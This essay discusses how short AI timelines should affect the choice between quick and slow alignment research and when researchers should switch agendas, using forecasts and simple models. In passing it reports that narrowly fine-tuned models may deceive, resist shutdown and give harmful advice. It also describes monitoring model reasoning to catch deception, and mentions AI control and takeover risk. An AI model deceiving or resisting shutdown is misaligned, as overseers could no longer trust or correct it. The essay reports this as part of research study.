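# Short AI timelines and the turnover of alignment research agendas

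## Timelines, research agendas and the question of urgency

Alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. It is part of AI safety, which Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the field every year, describes as technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. Alignment research includes experiments on the language models companies sell today, as well as work closer to pure mathematics that would apply to systems nobody has built.

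Many alignment researchers believe that transformative AI is only a few years away. The term means AI that changes civilisation as a whole, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. Researchers who believe this have an obvious reason to choose work that will help soon, and perhaps to change direction whenever something more pressing turns up. Others in the field worry that the hardest problems need many years of connected work, and that researchers in a hurry will keep abandoning it half done. The dispute is hard to settle partly because people draw different conclusions from the same forecast.

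### Quick and slow research agendas

LessWrong is a forum where alignment researchers publish much of their early work. Its wiki page *Research Agendas* defines the term loosely as the areas that a person or group works on, or would like others to work on. Judging whether anyone finished an agenda requires a stricter definition, so here a research agenda means a connected line of research with a stated aim, a method and a reason to think it would help.

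Arb records that reason for each agenda as its "theory of change". One agenda is to monitor the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Its theory of change is roughly that if this text reflects what the model is doing, a supervisor who reads it can catch deception before it causes harm. According to the entry, this works only if the text stays faithful to the underlying process, even when training puts pressure on it. Because the entry includes this condition, researchers can check it and learn from the agenda even if it fails.

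An agenda matures when its results are solid enough for other people to build on or use in making and checking AI systems. Payoff time is the time between starting a piece of research and seeing it have that kind of practical effect, and it varies greatly between agendas.

Emergent misalignment is among the faster agendas to produce results. Researchers fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, here of one narrow antisocial task, and then test it on unrelated matters. According to Arb, such models may deceive, resist shutdown, give harmful advice and express extremist sympathies, although nobody trained or rewarded those behaviours directly. Everything the experiment needs already exists, and a negative result would appear as quickly as a positive one. Arb says this new agenda "quickly led to a stream of exciting work", and the review's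 web page, *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, lists 17 papers on it. That many papers suggest fast progress but do not make the agenda mature, because its aim is to predict and prevent the effect, and producing it in a laboratory is only a first step.

Agent foundations is one of the slowest agendas. It is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, decisions and agency are, independent of any particular AI system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, organised its technical agenda around three questions, quoted in the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*: how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably make in the first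 version. Tests on current models do not answer these questions. A researcher has to find a definition of "goal" that fits any agent, prove something about it, and start again when the definition turns out to miss an important case. Because each step depends on the previous one, the work needs serial time, meaning calendar time that extra people cannot shorten. For years, an outsider may be unable to tell slow progress from none.

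### What the forecasts are forecasts of

A person's timelines are their beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. They are best given as probabilities for different dates, such as 10% by the end of 2027, 50% by 2033, and 20% for some time after 2050. The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, not a prediction that transformative AI will arrive that year. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord complains that when someone names a year, listeners think they can start objecting in that year if nothing has happened. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast shows why this is misleading. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, names 2028 as the single most likely year for AI at the level of top experts, but gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then.

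Forecasters also differ in which event they are predicting. Several prominent forecasts use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), or a similar term, for events that could happen years apart.

In October, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, down from the three to five years he gave earlier in the year (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, citing a Wall Street Journal profile). Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI, which he says must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity.

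Shane Legg, another co-founder of the same laboratory, gives "minimal AGI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes this as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Minimal AGI is a lower bar than the full AGI Hassabis forecasts, though the dates look close. Legg expects full AGI, with abilities such as producing new scientific theories, only three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, later than Hassabis expects.

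In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a November conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher with a reputation for long timelines. They discussed an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research and so produce better AI systems. Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance that such a loop will yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and quoting either of his estimates alone would give a misleading picture of his views.

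The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June from a survey run in April and May. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the year in which most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance of it happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Without the assumption, the experts'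 answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%).

Such a demanding definition explains some of the gap between 2028 and 2050, but surely not all of it. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra all forecast the same event, when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did remotely. All three were well informed and had spent hundreds of hours on the question, yet *AI Timelines* records medians of 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. Erdil's median for a roughly similar event is now 2040, compared with 2063 in the earlier forecast.

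There is also some reason to discount the late dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of predictions and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the institute's own survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Underestimating progress over the next eight months does not make the panel wrong about 2050, but it counts slightly against its forecasts.

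Some people who work on alignment have far shorter timelines than any of these medians. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. That condition matters as much as the probability, because some of the people who make such forecasts are also working to bring about a slowdown.

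### Three claims about urgency

What should a researcher with short timelines do? Nikola Jurkovic gives an unusually direct answer. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and urges most non-technical people in AI safety to leave what they are doing for plans that could pay off in 6 to 12 months, chiefly lobbying AI companies and the government of California for a pause. The advice combines a preference for quick work with a call to change course now. Three separate claims tend to run together in discussions of this kind:

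- Short timelines favour work with a short payoff time.
- Short timelines favour frequent pivots. A pivot is a decision by a researcher or an organisation to leave one agenda for another.
- Acting on short timelines causes churn, the repeated starting and dropping of agendas before they have matured or had a proper test.

The claims about quick work and pivots are advice, whereas the claim about churn is causal and could be true even if the advice were sound.

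A hypothetical case shows how someone can accept the advice about quick work but reject the advice about pivots. A researcher is certain that transformative AI will arrive in four years. A monitoring tool would take two years to reach users and a theory of agency would take ten, so the researcher chooses the tool. Nine of those 24 months are ramp-up time, which a newcomer to an agenda needs to become productive. A second tool on the same agenda needs no ramp-up and takes 15 months, so a researcher who stays will have finished two tools by month 39. A researcher who moves to a new agenda every year will spend nine months of each year learning and three producing, and will finish nothing before the deadline. A nearer deadline also means that each pivot takes up a larger share of the time left, nearly a fifth of four years compared with less than a twentieth of twenty.

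By the same arithmetic, somebody who is two years into the ten-year theory should pivot once. Further pivots can make sense if the prospects of agendas change quickly enough, for instance if each new generation of models makes last year's question pointless or opens up a far better one. The case for frequent pivots therefore depends on how fast those prospects change, which a forecast of when AI will arrive does not settle.

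A preference for quick work can lead to frequent pivoting because forecasts change. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), Jurkovic put the median for AGI three years off, in 2027. An edit in February 2026 moved it to the end of 2029 because real-world effects had been smaller than expected. Another in November 2026 returned it to about the end of 2027, mainly because of a METR report on research automation at the AI company Anthropic. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that Kokotajlo and a colleague, Eli Lifland, also pushed their dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. It is reasonable to revise a forecast on new evidence, but a researcher who had chosen a new agenda to fit each of Jurkovic's medians would have pivoted twice in nine months and ended up facing the original deadline. A researcher who plans for the whole range of dates has less reason to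 switch, because a two-year shift in the median leaves most of that range in place.

### Evidence for each claim

The claim about quick work depends on how likely each date is, how long real agendas take to produce results, and how much good the work would do if it arrived in time. The last of these involves leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a given date, regardless of how likely that date is. Few people are working on these problems now, so each may do more good if AI comes early. A researcher who thinks an early date is unlikely might therefore still prepare for it. But a slow project with a large enough benefit can be the better choice even if it might come too late.

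The claim about pivots needs different evidence, such as measurements of how long researchers take to become productive in a new field and comparisons between those who changed fields and similar researchers who stayed. People often leave a field because their work there is going badly, so these comparisons should check whether a poor record after the move began before it.

Assessing the claim about turnover requires knowing how much the field acts on short timelines, and informed people disagree about this. Ord thinks that those already working on AI risk hedge strongly against short timelines and may even be betting on them, while admitting that nobody can see the full range of work. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, says that the field overemphasises plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Jurkovic finds that most non-technical people are not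 pursuing plans likely to pay off within a year. They could all be right, since a three-year project would miss Jurkovic's one-year horizon but fall well within Benson-Tilsen's ten years.

Even a long list of abandoned agendas would not establish that urgency was the cause, because some agendas are abandoned when they fail. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, announced a "strategic pivot" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) after publishing negative results for one of its methods, and dropping a method that has had a fair test is not churn. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, argues that job and funding incentives work against ambitious safety research, which would push people towards small, safe projects whatever their timelines. Braun also praises researchers whose ambitious directions "have not panned out (or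 have yet to pan out!)", and as that wording suggests, a failed agenda and one that needs more time can look identical from outside. In a reply, Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research saw the opposite problem, arguing that too many people had worked on interpretability for too long with overambitious goals, at the expense of other things they could have done.

The best evidence for why researchers abandoned an agenda would be what they wrote when they did so. If they got a result that they had said in advance would count against the agenda, it failed. Urgency is the more likely cause if they cited short timelines and had not yet run the test they had planned.

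## How much an uncertain deadline should discount slow work

A slow project can be worth more than a quick one and still be the wrong choice, because AI may arrive before the slow project has any effect. Once a researcher has assigned a probability to each possible arrival date, working out how much to discount the slow project is partly arithmetic. Toby Ord addressed this question in 2014, when he thought the deadline was decades away, and again in 2026.

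### What to do early and what to leave until later

Ord wrote the earlier essay, which is about existential risk, for the Global Priorities Project in Oxford. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Among the most prominent AI researchers, the median was 2050. He therefore planned for a deadline 25 to 35 years away.

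With so much time left, Ord thought that specific research should mostly wait, because of what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of one kind of AI may learn at the end that a different part of the problem was the critical one, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord found it quite plausible that doing specific research immediately was worth less than a tenth as much as doing it later.

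Other kinds of work are worth more if they are done early. Course setting means working out whether people are working on the wrong thing, and redirecting them. Self-improvement includes education and anything else that makes a person or an organisation more capable in the long term. Growth means using labour now to gain more labour later, by investing money or persuading others to join. Ord wrote that an hour of early movement building could very well yield a hundred hours of work. He guessed that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might produce ten times as much value.

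Serial depth is Ord's term for the number of stages that have to follow one another. Research with many such stages takes time, so it has to start early. Ord was less certain of this than of his other points. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how the benefit of starting early compared with the risk of starting on the wrong problem.

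Overall, he advised putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth for a decade, then concentrating on specific research in the decades after that. He allowed exceptions, such as early research that shows whether a risk is credible or makes the subject respectable enough to attract academics. Anyone who followed this advice exactly would have turned to specific research in about 2024.

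If the deadline is three years away instead of thirty, much of this advice reverses. There is little reason to wait for a clearer view, because the dangerous systems will probably resemble ones that already exist. A five-year doctorate ends too late to be useful. A movement that grows by 20% a year is six times larger after ten years but only 1.7 times larger after three. Course setting can still be worthwhile, but it has to produce a larger improvement. A three-month review of a research programme has to make the remaining 33 months 9% more productive to make up for the time it takes, whereas with thirty years ahead an improvement of less than 1% would be enough.

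A nearer deadline strengthens the case for starting today on work whose many steps must be done in order, as long as there is still time to finish them. If there isn't, there is no case for starting unless AI systems could finish the work.

By Ord's reasoning, a deadline known to be close would favour quick, specific research. But nobody knows whether the deadline is close, and his later essay is about what to do under that uncertainty.

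### The discount for arriving too late

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, by which he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with a 10% chance that it arrives within 3 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 100. Ord argues that when someone is this uncertain, every plan they make should take account of the whole range of dates, not just the most likely scenario.

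For a project with a known payoff time, this comes down to one multiplication:

**expected value = naive value × probability that AI arrives after the payoff time**

The naive value is what the project would be worth if it were certain to pay off in time.

Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he estimates takes about five years to pay off, counting planning, finding a publisher, writing, publication, and a further year or more before it has much effect. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he believed there was no time left for another. He now thinks he overrated this argument, because he forecasts only about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. Another book would therefore keep 80% of its naive value, so it is the better choice if it is more than 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8) as good as something certain to pay off in time.

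The discount is much larger on Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, which Ord reproduces and which has a median of 2030. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Five years from March 2026 is March 2031, after his median but before the next term ends in January 2033, so the chance of being too late is between 50% and 63%. About 55% is a fair estimate because the date is soon after the median. The book would keep 45% of its naive value and would have to be about 2.2 times as good as the alternative.

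The table repeats the calculation for other payoff times, counted from March 2026. "Times better" is how much better the slow project must be than one certain to pay off in time.

| Payoff time | Value kept, Ord's forecast | Times better | Value kept, Kokotajlo's forecast | Times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 90% | 1.1 | about 70% | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 80% | 1.25 | about 45% | 2.2 |
| 12 years | 50% | 2 | under 24% | over 4 |

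Kokotajlo and Ord forecast different events. Kokotajlo's is the arrival of a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while Ord's is a point at which AI is already speeding up science and technology across the world. The gap between them could be long. In a July interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin 2026), Ord said that an extraordinarily intelligent system might need from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Two people who agreed about the technology could therefore arrive at different discounts. A project's deadline is the date after which it would no longer help. Methods for controlling the first expert-level systems have to be ready for Kokotajlo's event, but a book meant to influence governments might still do some good after it.

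Ord's median was still 2038 in July. Kokotajlo's dates have moved earlier, and in November he gave better-than-even odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029. On those odds, even a project that takes a little over two years would keep less than half its value.

Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because best options are often several times better than the runners-up. This depends heavily on the forecast. A project that takes five years to pay off is worth choosing on either forecast if it is three times as good as the alternative, but only on Ord's if it is 1.5 times as good. Nobody knows how often people's best options are that much better than the rest.

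### Whether work does more good if AI comes early

The formula treats success as equally valuable whenever AI arrives, so it leaves out leverage, the extra value of working on AI safety while few others do. Ord thinks leverage sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. Including it in the formula would require knowing how it varies with the date.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a response to Ord's 2014 essay, works out how much to discount slow work when the deadline is uncertain. It assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work done on it, so each doubling of the work adds the same amount to that chance. An extra unit of work is then worth 1/x, where x is the total work done on the problem by the deadline. If AI comes early, x is small and an extra unit is worth more.

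Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, using the median guesses of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival. They judged current work 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, because people can see near dangers more clearly, and expected the later problem to receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on later arrival, even though early arrival was less likely.

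He then built a second model to err in the other direction. In this model, work attracts more work, so increasing the total work done on a problem by 1% keeps the total 1% higher until the deadline. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls, so the comparison depends on how much work each problem has had so far. His colleagues' median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival.

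Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two, and weakly favoured more work on early arrival. The inputs were very uncertain. Five people's guesses at how much more work the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. Using 1.4 instead of 10 cuts the first model's answer from 3.3 to below 0.5, which reverses the recommendation.

Kokotajlo asked other researchers about the same problem in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (2020). He leaned towards giving early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify. One reason was that safety-minded people already worked at the likely developers. If AI came within seven years, he put 40% on OpenAI building it, 20% on DeepMind and 40% on anyone else. He also reasoned that if AI came late, people like him might lose their influence to a war or another disaster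 before it arrived. Their savings would grow over a longer wait, but he thought this a weak reason to favour later dates, and he suspected that the effects of growing knowledge roughly cancelled out.

A sceptical commenter replied that leverage differs from person to person. This commenter claimed to be much better at finding new insights than at influencing companies or governments, and so expected to matter most if AI came from a new paradigm. Another weakness is that confidence about who will build AI can go out of date within a few years. Anthropic, now a leading developer, did not exist when Kokotajlo gave his odds.

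Forethought's note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) is a more systematic attempt, comparing scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The usual case for concentrating on the earliest date is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and that the risk of AI takeover is higher, partly because capabilities would probably rise faster and leave institutions less time to react. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that people can act more effectively on short timelines because they can better predict how AGI will be developed.

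Forethought accepts that these points are important but offers counterpoints. With more time, the people concerned about AI can build up money, researchers and understanding. The effective altruism movement, which many of these people come from, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. But governments and other funders will also have had longer to take up the problem, leaving fewer good opportunities for anyone else.

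Forethought and Kokotajlo disagree on an important assumption. In 2020 Kokotajlo expected a longer wait to end in a more sudden jump in capabilities, because spare computing power would have accumulated, and he counted this in favour of short timelines. Forethought expects a slower jump after a longer wait, because the difficulties that delay AI would also slow its later progress. Precise estimates of leverage deserve little trust because the direction of this effect is disputed.

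The less familiar part of Forethought's argument is that preventing a takeover is only worth as much as the future it saves. Somebody's impact is the reduction they make in the risk, multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. If a small group would seize permanent control anyway, there is less to save. Two researchers each estimated this value by multiplying four probabilities, each of which assumes that there is no AI takeover and that everything in the rows above has gone well:

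| Probability | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can strike deals with people who hold other values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
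| **Value of the future, as published** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |

On one researcher's figures, a future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much if AI research is automated in 2035 as in 2027 (0.27 ÷ 0.21, where 1 would mean a near-best future for certain). On the other's, it is worth 1.54 times as much, and Forethought summarises the two as 30 to 50% more. The greater risk of an extreme concentration of power is the main reason the value for 2027 is lower. For 2045, the main reason is the greater influence of authoritarian governments, especially China's. The first researcher's numbers for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 given, but this does not affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

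Forethought calls the note rough. The first researcher calls three of the four probabilities "illegible guesses", and the second feels "particularly un-confident" about the fourth. Both say they could easily have ranked the 2027 future first on a different day, and both consider the general idea more important than the numbers. Their estimates of the value for 2027 differ by almost a factor of five, so it would be unwise to read much into their ratios being fairly close.

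If the ratio is right, people have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they can reduce the risk by 30 to 50% more there than in the 2035 one. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in 2035, for example, would need to cut it by more than about 1.5 points in 2027. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could do this, because skilled people will be scarcer than money if time is short. Funders probably could not. They would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before new organisations and researchers were ready, whereas more time would let them build up gradually and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI workers under human control. Forethought therefore advises funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035. For people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover, such as making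 coups less likely, it tentatively recommends focusing on even longer timelines.

To add leverage to the earlier calculation, suppose that success is worth three times as much if AI arrives within five years as it is if AI arrives later. A slow project helps only if AI arrives later, while a quick one helps in both cases. On Ord's forecast, the quick project's expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 = 1.4. To match that, a slow project has to be 1.75 times as good (1.4 ÷ 0.8), up from 1.25 without leverage. On Kokotajlo's forecast, it has to be about 4.7 times as good.

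But quick work may lose its value. If a tool works only on current models and is useless by the time a late AI arrives, the quick project scores 0.6 on Ord's forecast, and a slow project would be the better choice even if it were only 0.8 times as good. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the slow project would still have to be 3.7 times as good. Forethought notes that quick projects also build a community of researchers who can turn to other problems later, which would preserve some of their value.

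### Preparing for a late arrival

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen takes the opposite view of leverage from Kokotajlo. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he argues that alignment is so hard that nobody will solve it well enough within five years, and that everyone dies if AGI arrives by then. On this view, alignment researchers have almost no leverage over an early arrival, however likely it is. Benson-Tilsen wants most of them to be open to ideas that will probably help only in twenty years, and he suggests that anyone who could not help in five years should work on something that helps in twenty or fifty. People who think an early arrival would be dangerous but survivable can instead take the same high risk as a reason to favor work that helps soon.

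His timelines are also unusually long. He gives AGI a 3 to 10% chance in the first 10 to 15 years and a further 40 to 45% in the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. He thinks AGI probably requires several more major ideas about intelligence, and that adding researchers barely speeds up their discovery because many of them depend on earlier ones. On this forecast, a 15-year project would keep at least 90% of its value. But his doubts about language models are based on 2023 models, and his median is 25 years later than the 2050 that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave this year.

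Benson-Tilsen also makes an argument about funding that does not depend on his timelines. Suppose everyone correctly agrees that quick projects deserve 80% of the field's effort, and each funder supports only the few projects at the top of its list. If those are all quick projects, slow ones get no money. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption of logarithmic returns, the best split would match the weights, so slow projects should get 20%, and the first of them would be worth far more than one more quick project. The shortage then sustains itself, because people do not propose slow projects that they expect nobody to fund, so funders see few good ones.

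This can happen only if funders ignore each other's grants. A funder who looked at the whole field and asked where the next grant would do the most good would find the neglected slow projects.

### Does the field underrate slow work?

Ord thinks that people working on transformative AI probably underrate work that needs five or more years to pay off. His evidence is fairly weak. He sees many more calls for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, but people do not always work on what others call for. A proper test would count projects by payoff time and compare the counts with the forecasts of the people who chose them.

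The slow projects Ord cites as successes are also a poor guide to alignment research. They are Giving What We Can, a charity-pledge group he co-founded in 2009 that more than 10,000 people have joined; the field of AI governance, which barely existed ten years ago; and his book *The Precipice*. He chose them knowing that they had worked. None is a technical research agenda, and they mainly brought in people, money and public attention. Ord argued in 2014 that nearsightedness does little to reduce the value of such resources, because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter.

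A technical agenda is harder to redirect. Ord observes that nine years before he wrote *Broad Timelines*, there were no large language models and no transformers, the neural networks they run on. A safety method designed for the systems of early 2017 could have been finished in plenty of time and still not have applied to the systems that came later. For research like this, the formula needs another factor, the probability that the result will still apply. If that probability is one half for a five-year project, the 80% from Ord's forecast falls to 40%, and the project has to be 2.5 times as good as a quick one that is sure to be useful. This should be less of a problem for agent foundations, which does not depend on any particular system, but it is uncertain whether its results would apply to the systems companies build.

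Whether people in the field are discounting slow work correctly also depends on their forecasts. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's March forecast is right to turn down a five-year project that is 1.5 times as good as the quick alternative. Ord could dispute the forecast, but not the choice given that forecast. The same person would be wrong to treat the median of 2030 as a cut-off and give no weight to work that pays off later, because a five-year project keeps nearly half its value on that forecast. Ord's claim is most convincing as a warning against this mistake.

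In his interview with Wiblin, Ord granted that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society will be least ready. But he rejected the advice that everyone should do only work that produces results within a year or two. He would rather have people specialise, so that together they prepare both for AI arriving next year and for AI arriving after 2040.

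A change in the forecast would give only some of these specialists a reason to pivot. Suppose new evidence brings every date in Ord's forecast two years closer. A five-year project then has about the same prospects as a seven-year project had before, and keeps roughly 70% of its value instead of 80%. To be worth continuing, it now has to be 1.4 times as good as the quick alternative, up from 1.25, so only people whose project is between 1.25 and 1.4 times as good should switch. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, the same shift raises the threshold from 2.2 to about 2.7. Ramp-up time further reduces the number who should switch, because a quick project takes longer for someone who is new to it.

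## Serial research time and what restarts do to it

A funder can often bring a project's result forward by hiring more people, and a researcher who leaves an agenda halfway delays or sometimes prevents its result. Discounting a slow project for the risk of being late ignores both effects because it treats the result's timing as fixed. The size of each effect depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence.

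### Soares's model

Nate Soares of MIRI offers a simple model in *A note about differential technological development* (2022), in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are divided into chunks that each take one person five years, and researchers can work on any number of them in parallel. The other 100 person-years make up four chunks of 25 years. Researchers can also work on these four in parallel, but each takes at least 25 years because its steps must be done in order.

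If AGI is 26 years away, 40 people can finish the programme in time. Four start on the long chunks immediately and finish in year 25, and the other 36 complete all 180 short chunks in the same period, five each. If AGI is 24 years away, all four long chunks are still a year from completion when it arrives. Hiring 4,000 people would get the short chunks done in five years, but the long chunks would still take 25. With only 20 people the whole programme would take 50 years, so in this model hiring shortens the programme only up to 40 people.

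Soares aimed the model at people who speed up AI, not people who change agendas. He often heard the argument that a piece of research was good on balance because it advanced alignment more than AI capabilities. In the model, research that completed all 900 parallel person-years but moved AGI from 26 years away to 24 would leave the problem unsolved. Soares gives much the same answer to people who expect many talented researchers to join once dangerous systems exist. Those researchers would add plenty of person-years, but he expects at most a handful of calendar years to remain by then.

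The numbers are invented, and Soares says his real view is more complicated. One commenter pointed out that "serial" and "parallel" are matters of degree. Even a short chunk takes five years no matter how many people are available, and the long chunks can be done at the same time. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the earliest finishing date. Ord's serial depth is a similar idea, but measured in stages instead of years.

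### Which alignment work is serial

Soares's clearest example of parallel work is "AI psychologizing", his term for studying an artificial mind once one exists. With good enough tools for looking inside it, a very large number of people could each examine some part of how it thinks. As a rule of thumb, he expects work to be more parallel the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, because many people can make observations at the same time.

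Soares calls work serial when it needs a theory of minds or of optimisation, or when researchers don't yet have the right concepts for the problem. He gives two reasons from the history of science. First, some advances seem to need a person who goes away for several years and rebuilds the basic ideas, as he thinks Einstein did for general relativity and Grothendieck for algebraic geometry. Second, technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation learns the technical machinery from its teachers, is young enough to see the problem differently, and replaces the concepts. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough, however large the field becomes, and Soares thinks even 25 years would be fast.

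These are a few famous cases, and Soares does not count how often important discoveries came about this way. Still, other people in the field divide the work along similar lines. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* (2026) calls a research direction parallel if people can make progress on many threads without needing much context from one another. Its examples include AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. A direction is serial if it has a central bottleneck that nobody knows how to divide up, perhaps because nobody understands it well enough. Most agent foundations work is serial.

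### When a pivot pays

Soares does not discuss pivots. The extension that follows is not his, and its numbers are only illustrative.

Two researchers have six years left and start on the same agenda, which they both already know. It needs five years of work in sequence. The first researcher stays and finishes with a year to spare. The second switches to a new agenda every two years and loses six months to ramp-up each time. That makes two productive years on the first agenda and one and a half on each of the others. The total is five years, as much as the first agenda needed, but it is spread over three unfinished agendas, which are 40%, 30% and 30% complete if each needs five years. Ramp-up took only one year of the six, and most of the damage came from never staying with an agenda long enough to finish it.

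Some progress may carry over from one agenda to the next. If half of everything learned so far remained useful after each switch, the second researcher would finish with the equivalent of 2.75 years' progress on the last agenda, only a little more than half of what that agenda needs.

The effect of a pivot also depends on whether someone else continues the work. Suppose three researchers rotate among three agendas every two years, and each can pick up where the last one stopped after six months of learning. Every agenda then gets five productive years and finishes exactly at the deadline. Turnover delays these agendas by a year, whereas the lone researcher's pivots end the agendas left behind.

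For agendas that produce value steadily, a simple rule gives the point at which switching is worth it. Let T be the time left, s the ramp-up time, and v_old and v_new the value that the researcher would produce per year on the old and new agendas. Staying produces v_old × T. Switching produces v_new × (T − s), because nothing comes out during ramp-up. Switching is better when

v_new × (T − s) > v_old × T

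If the new agenda is the more productive one, this rearranges to

**T > s × v_new ÷ (v_new − v_old)**

If ramp-up takes a year and the new agenda is 1.5 times as productive, the time left, T, has to be more than three years (1 × 1.5 ÷ 0.5). The table gives the minimum T for other cases.

| Productivity of new agenda relative to old | Ramp-up of 6 months | Ramp-up of 1 year | Ramp-up of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
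| 1.1 times | 5.5 years | 11 years | 22 years |
| 1.25 times | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| 2 times | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 3 times | 9 months | 1.5 years | 3 years |

A nearer deadline can be a reason not to switch agendas. If a new agenda is 1.5 times as productive but takes a year of ramp-up with no output, switching to it raises total output by 35% when ten years remain and lowers it by 25% when two remain.

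The rule also counts against repeated pivots, even in a fast-moving field. Suppose a researcher has six years left, an agenda 1.5 times as productive as the last one appears every two years, and each switch requires a year of ramp-up with no output. If one unit of value is a year's output on the first agenda, never switching produces six units. Taking only the first opportunity produces 6.5. Taking both produces 5.75, which is worse than never switching, because the second switch leaves just one productive year.

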